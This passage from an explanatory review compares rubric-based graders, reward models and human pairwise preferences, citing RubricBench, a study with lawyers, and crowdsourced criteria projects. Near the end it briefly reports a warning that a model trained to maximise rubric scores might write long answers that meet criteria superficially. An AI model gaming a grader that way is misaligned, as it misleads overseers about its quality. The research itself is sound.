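| Same model after further training | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| People (100 pairs) | – | 97% | 95% |

Scenarios were probably harder for the original model because it had to work out what the student would want. Further training, which included about 10,000 pairs of opposite preferences in each format, largely fixed this. However, GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the training and test examples, and the researchers had made them easy to judge for anyone who knew the context. On a dataset from other researchers, the same training raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7%.

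Models also sometimes ignored the context. The researchers took real users' choices between chatbot responses and added an instruction to give poor responses higher ratings. Without this instruction, the original reward model matched 77.6% of the choices, so following it fully would have reduced the figure to about 22%. The figure fell only to 64.8%, and to 51.8% for the model with further training, about halfway to a complete reversal.

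A model that follows conditions perfectly can still apply the wrong one. Pitis and colleagues prove that a preference model's error is at most the sum of two parts, its error when given the right context and the change in its prediction caused by assuming the wrong one. Suppose the woman from the earlier example asks why the sky is blue because she wants a lesson, so a long answer is worth 2 points more to her than a short one. The model would predict an advantage of 1.5 points if told that she wants a lesson, but it treats her question as a factual one and predicts −2. Its error is 4 points, of which 0.5 comes from underestimating how much she likes long lessons and 3.5 from misreading her request. Asking her what she meant would therefore reduce the error far more than collecting more comparisons of lessons.

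### Testing rubrics against human choices

If a rubric captures what people want, a grader that uses it should usually pick the same responses as they do. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,147 hard pairs of responses. In many pairs, the response that people rejected looked better, for example because it was much longer. People wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses, and the researchers compared these rubrics with ones written by the judging models.

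| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Without a rubric, two of these judges did worse than guessing because they relied on the misleading features. The human rubrics helped a great deal, so people can write criteria in advance that match most human choices. But this did not test how well individuals know their own preferences, because two people drafted each rubric, a reviewer merged the drafts and removed subjective criteria, and the labels came from existing datasets.

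Newer models may write better rubrics, but GPT-5.4 still matched only 60.3% of the labels with its own. This figure comes from Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, who suggest that models tend to list general virtues, such as clarity, that both responses may have. Their alternative is to derive criteria from human comparisons. A language model proposes criteria that distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones, and a program learns how important each criterion is and which prompts it matters for. Each criterion then contributes

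relevance to the prompt × importance × difference between the responses

to the comparison. Seeing a doctor can therefore count heavily for a headache and not at all for a kettle.

With six criteria per prompt, this method matched 82.8% of the labels, compared with 83.1% when the same judge used human rubrics. On safety questions, however, it matched 83.8%, compared with 92.5% with human rubrics. The overall result may be somewhat too high, because the method learned from about 36,600 comparisons in HelpSteer3, one of the datasets from which Zhang and colleagues drew their test pairs. The researchers removed overlapping text, but the method could still have learned habits shared by that dataset's annotators.

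Criteria learned from comparisons did less well on long research reports, where experts disagree more. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), two experts agreed on the better report 71.4% of the time, and a model trained to write rubrics reached 65.7% accuracy. The researchers treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit. But by the same calculation as for retests, a model that always picked the report most experts preferred could match up to about 83% of the experts' answers, so the remaining errors may not all come from ambiguous cases.

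### Lawyers using rubrics and comparisons

Yang and colleagues had 51 lawyers judge AI-written legal documents both with rubrics and by pairwise comparison. For each of 30 tasks, the researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents that were excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as precision and depth. For some tasks, each lawyer scored one document of each kind with a rubric written by other legal experts. For other tasks, the lawyer compared the documents in pairs.

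When lawyers compared two documents, they preferred the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. When they scored documents with the rubrics, the one meant to be better got the higher score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. A typical comparison took 1.9 minutes, while scoring a single document took 4.7 minutes.

Length accounts for much of this difference. The document meant to be better was also longer in over 99% of comparisons. The researchers therefore brought back 12 lawyers to judge 300 of the pairs again, after replacing the weaker document in each pair with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The lawyers had chosen the excellent document 70.3% of the time, but now chose it only 43.7% of the time. If being longer helped the excellent document as much as being shorter hurt it, they would have chosen it about 57% of the time when the documents were equally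 long, halfway between these figures. This is not far above the 54.2% for rubrics, though the two figures come from different sets of comparisons.

A longer legal analysis may be more useful, so the lawyers were not necessarily wrong to prefer it. The rubrics may also have measured something else, since experts had written them to grade legal work, not to detect which instructions Claude had received.

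The lawyers did not write the rubrics they used, and each lawyer judged a given task by only one method. The study therefore does not show whether a lawyer's own rubric would reproduce that lawyer's comparisons.

### Where rubrics fail

Missing criteria were the main problem in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Gemini-3-Flash matched 75.4% of the labels when it used two human criteria per prompt and 85.3% when it used up to eight. Rubrics written by models included only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and most of the criteria in those rubrics matched none of the human ones.

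One user asked what the savings on 120,000 would be after 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the response to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the grader preferred a response that had assumed 3%. On safety questions, the models' rubrics often left out the need to refuse. Gemini-3-Flash matched 25% of the safety labels with its own rubrics and 91% with human ones.

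Inaccurate weights may do less damage. In tests of Yuanbao Search, the grader agreed with people 79.3% of the time. Giving all criteria equal weight lowered this by only 0.3 percentage points, while removing the criteria that subtract points for faults lowered it by 6.5. Weights can change the winner only when each response is better on some criteria, and even then different weights often produce the same winner. But they can decide close cases. In the kettle and headache example, equal weights would leave the brief answer ahead for the kettle, but the two answers about headaches would tie because each meets two of the three criteria.

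*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) proposes a more careful way to set weights. A language model compares two criteria at a time and picks the one that matters more for the prompt, and a program combines these judgments into weights. This resembles the questionnaire in which laptop buyers divided points between two attributes, except that a model makes the judgments.

Criteria can also be too vague or too coarse to separate two responses. In the legal study, about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. A tie may mean that both documents covered a point, even if one explained it much better. A grader that sees both responses at once can detect this difference. In *CriterAlign* (2026), a study of preferences between pieces of code, graders that checked each response separately matched human choices 47.5% to 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing. Comparing the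 two responses on each criterion raised this to 61.8%, but comparing them without criteria gave 60.4%, so the criteria added little. *MENLO* (2025), which tests judgments of how native-like responses sound in 47 languages, similarly found that detailed human guidelines improved pairwise judging by only about one point.

Finally, a grader can misapply a good rubric. Zhang and colleagues describe a request for a screenplay about an NFL quarterback, for which the rubric required a real NFL quarterback. The grader found that both responses failed this requirement, then chose between them by counting how many criteria each met. In another case, it found that a response lacked the complete code the rubric required, but chose it anyway for its better explanation. Zhang and colleagues suggest marking some criteria as binding. A human annotator could make similar mistakes, but a grader applied to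 every response in training would repeat them far more often.

### Public input to written principles

In a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on statements about how an AI should behave and to add their own. The researchers turned widely supported statements into a constitution and trained a model on it. They then compared this model with one trained on Anthropic's own principles, using tests of ability and social bias. The tests did not measure whether participants would have preferred the answers of the model trained on the public's constitution.

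For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), over 1,000 people worldwide ranked actual responses, so they did not have to state general principles. OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec and changed the document in response to some of the disagreements.

For *What are human values* (2024), a language model interviewed 500 Americans about the values behind their views on three divisive prompts, including one about abortion. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the result was fair even if their own value was not voted the wisest. This is evidence that people accept such interviews, but it does not show that the values they described would predict their choices between responses.

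Hitzig and colleagues came closer to testing this with their crowdsourced criteria. About 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four responses to each of up to 20 prompts on contested subjects. After each ranking, they rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add and rate their own. The researchers removed unusable entries, such as "+1" and a request to "be neutral and take a position on one side".

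The remaining criteria often conflicted because people wanted different things. For a question about the economics of polygyny in Senegal, one person wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another wanted the relevant Islamic context. In one version of the rubrics, the researchers kept all of these criteria and weighted each by its average rating and the number of people who had rated it:

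weight = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

Each criterion's weight was its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion with an average rating of 8 from 16 people therefore got a weight of 16, while one that only its writer saw and rated 8 got a weight of 8. To score a response, the researchers added up the weights of the criteria it met and divided the total by the highest possible score. In a second version, they kept at most four popular and compatible criteria per prompt and counted them equally.

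To check the rubrics, the researchers had 982 people rank three responses to each prompt in a subset of the prompts: the highest-ranked response from the original study and two new rewrites of it. With either version of the rubrics, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time. When the researchers combined participants' rankings into one for each prompt, the scores matched the combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. Group preferences are easier to predict because individual differences partly cancel out.

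The predictions were about as accurate for new participants as for the 685 in the original study, so the rubrics seem to capture shared preferences rather than those particular to the people who supplied the criteria. OpenAI presents the rubrics mainly as a tool for diagnosis and research, and warns that a model trained to maximise the score might learn to write long answers that meet many criteria superficially.

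Because Hitzig and colleagues pooled everyone's criteria, their results do not show whether each participant's criteria predict their own choices. The original study collected both, so researchers could compare them for each person. But participants rated the criteria after ranking the responses, and may have chosen ratings that justified the ranking. A fairer test would use each person's criteria to predict how they rank new responses a few weeks later.
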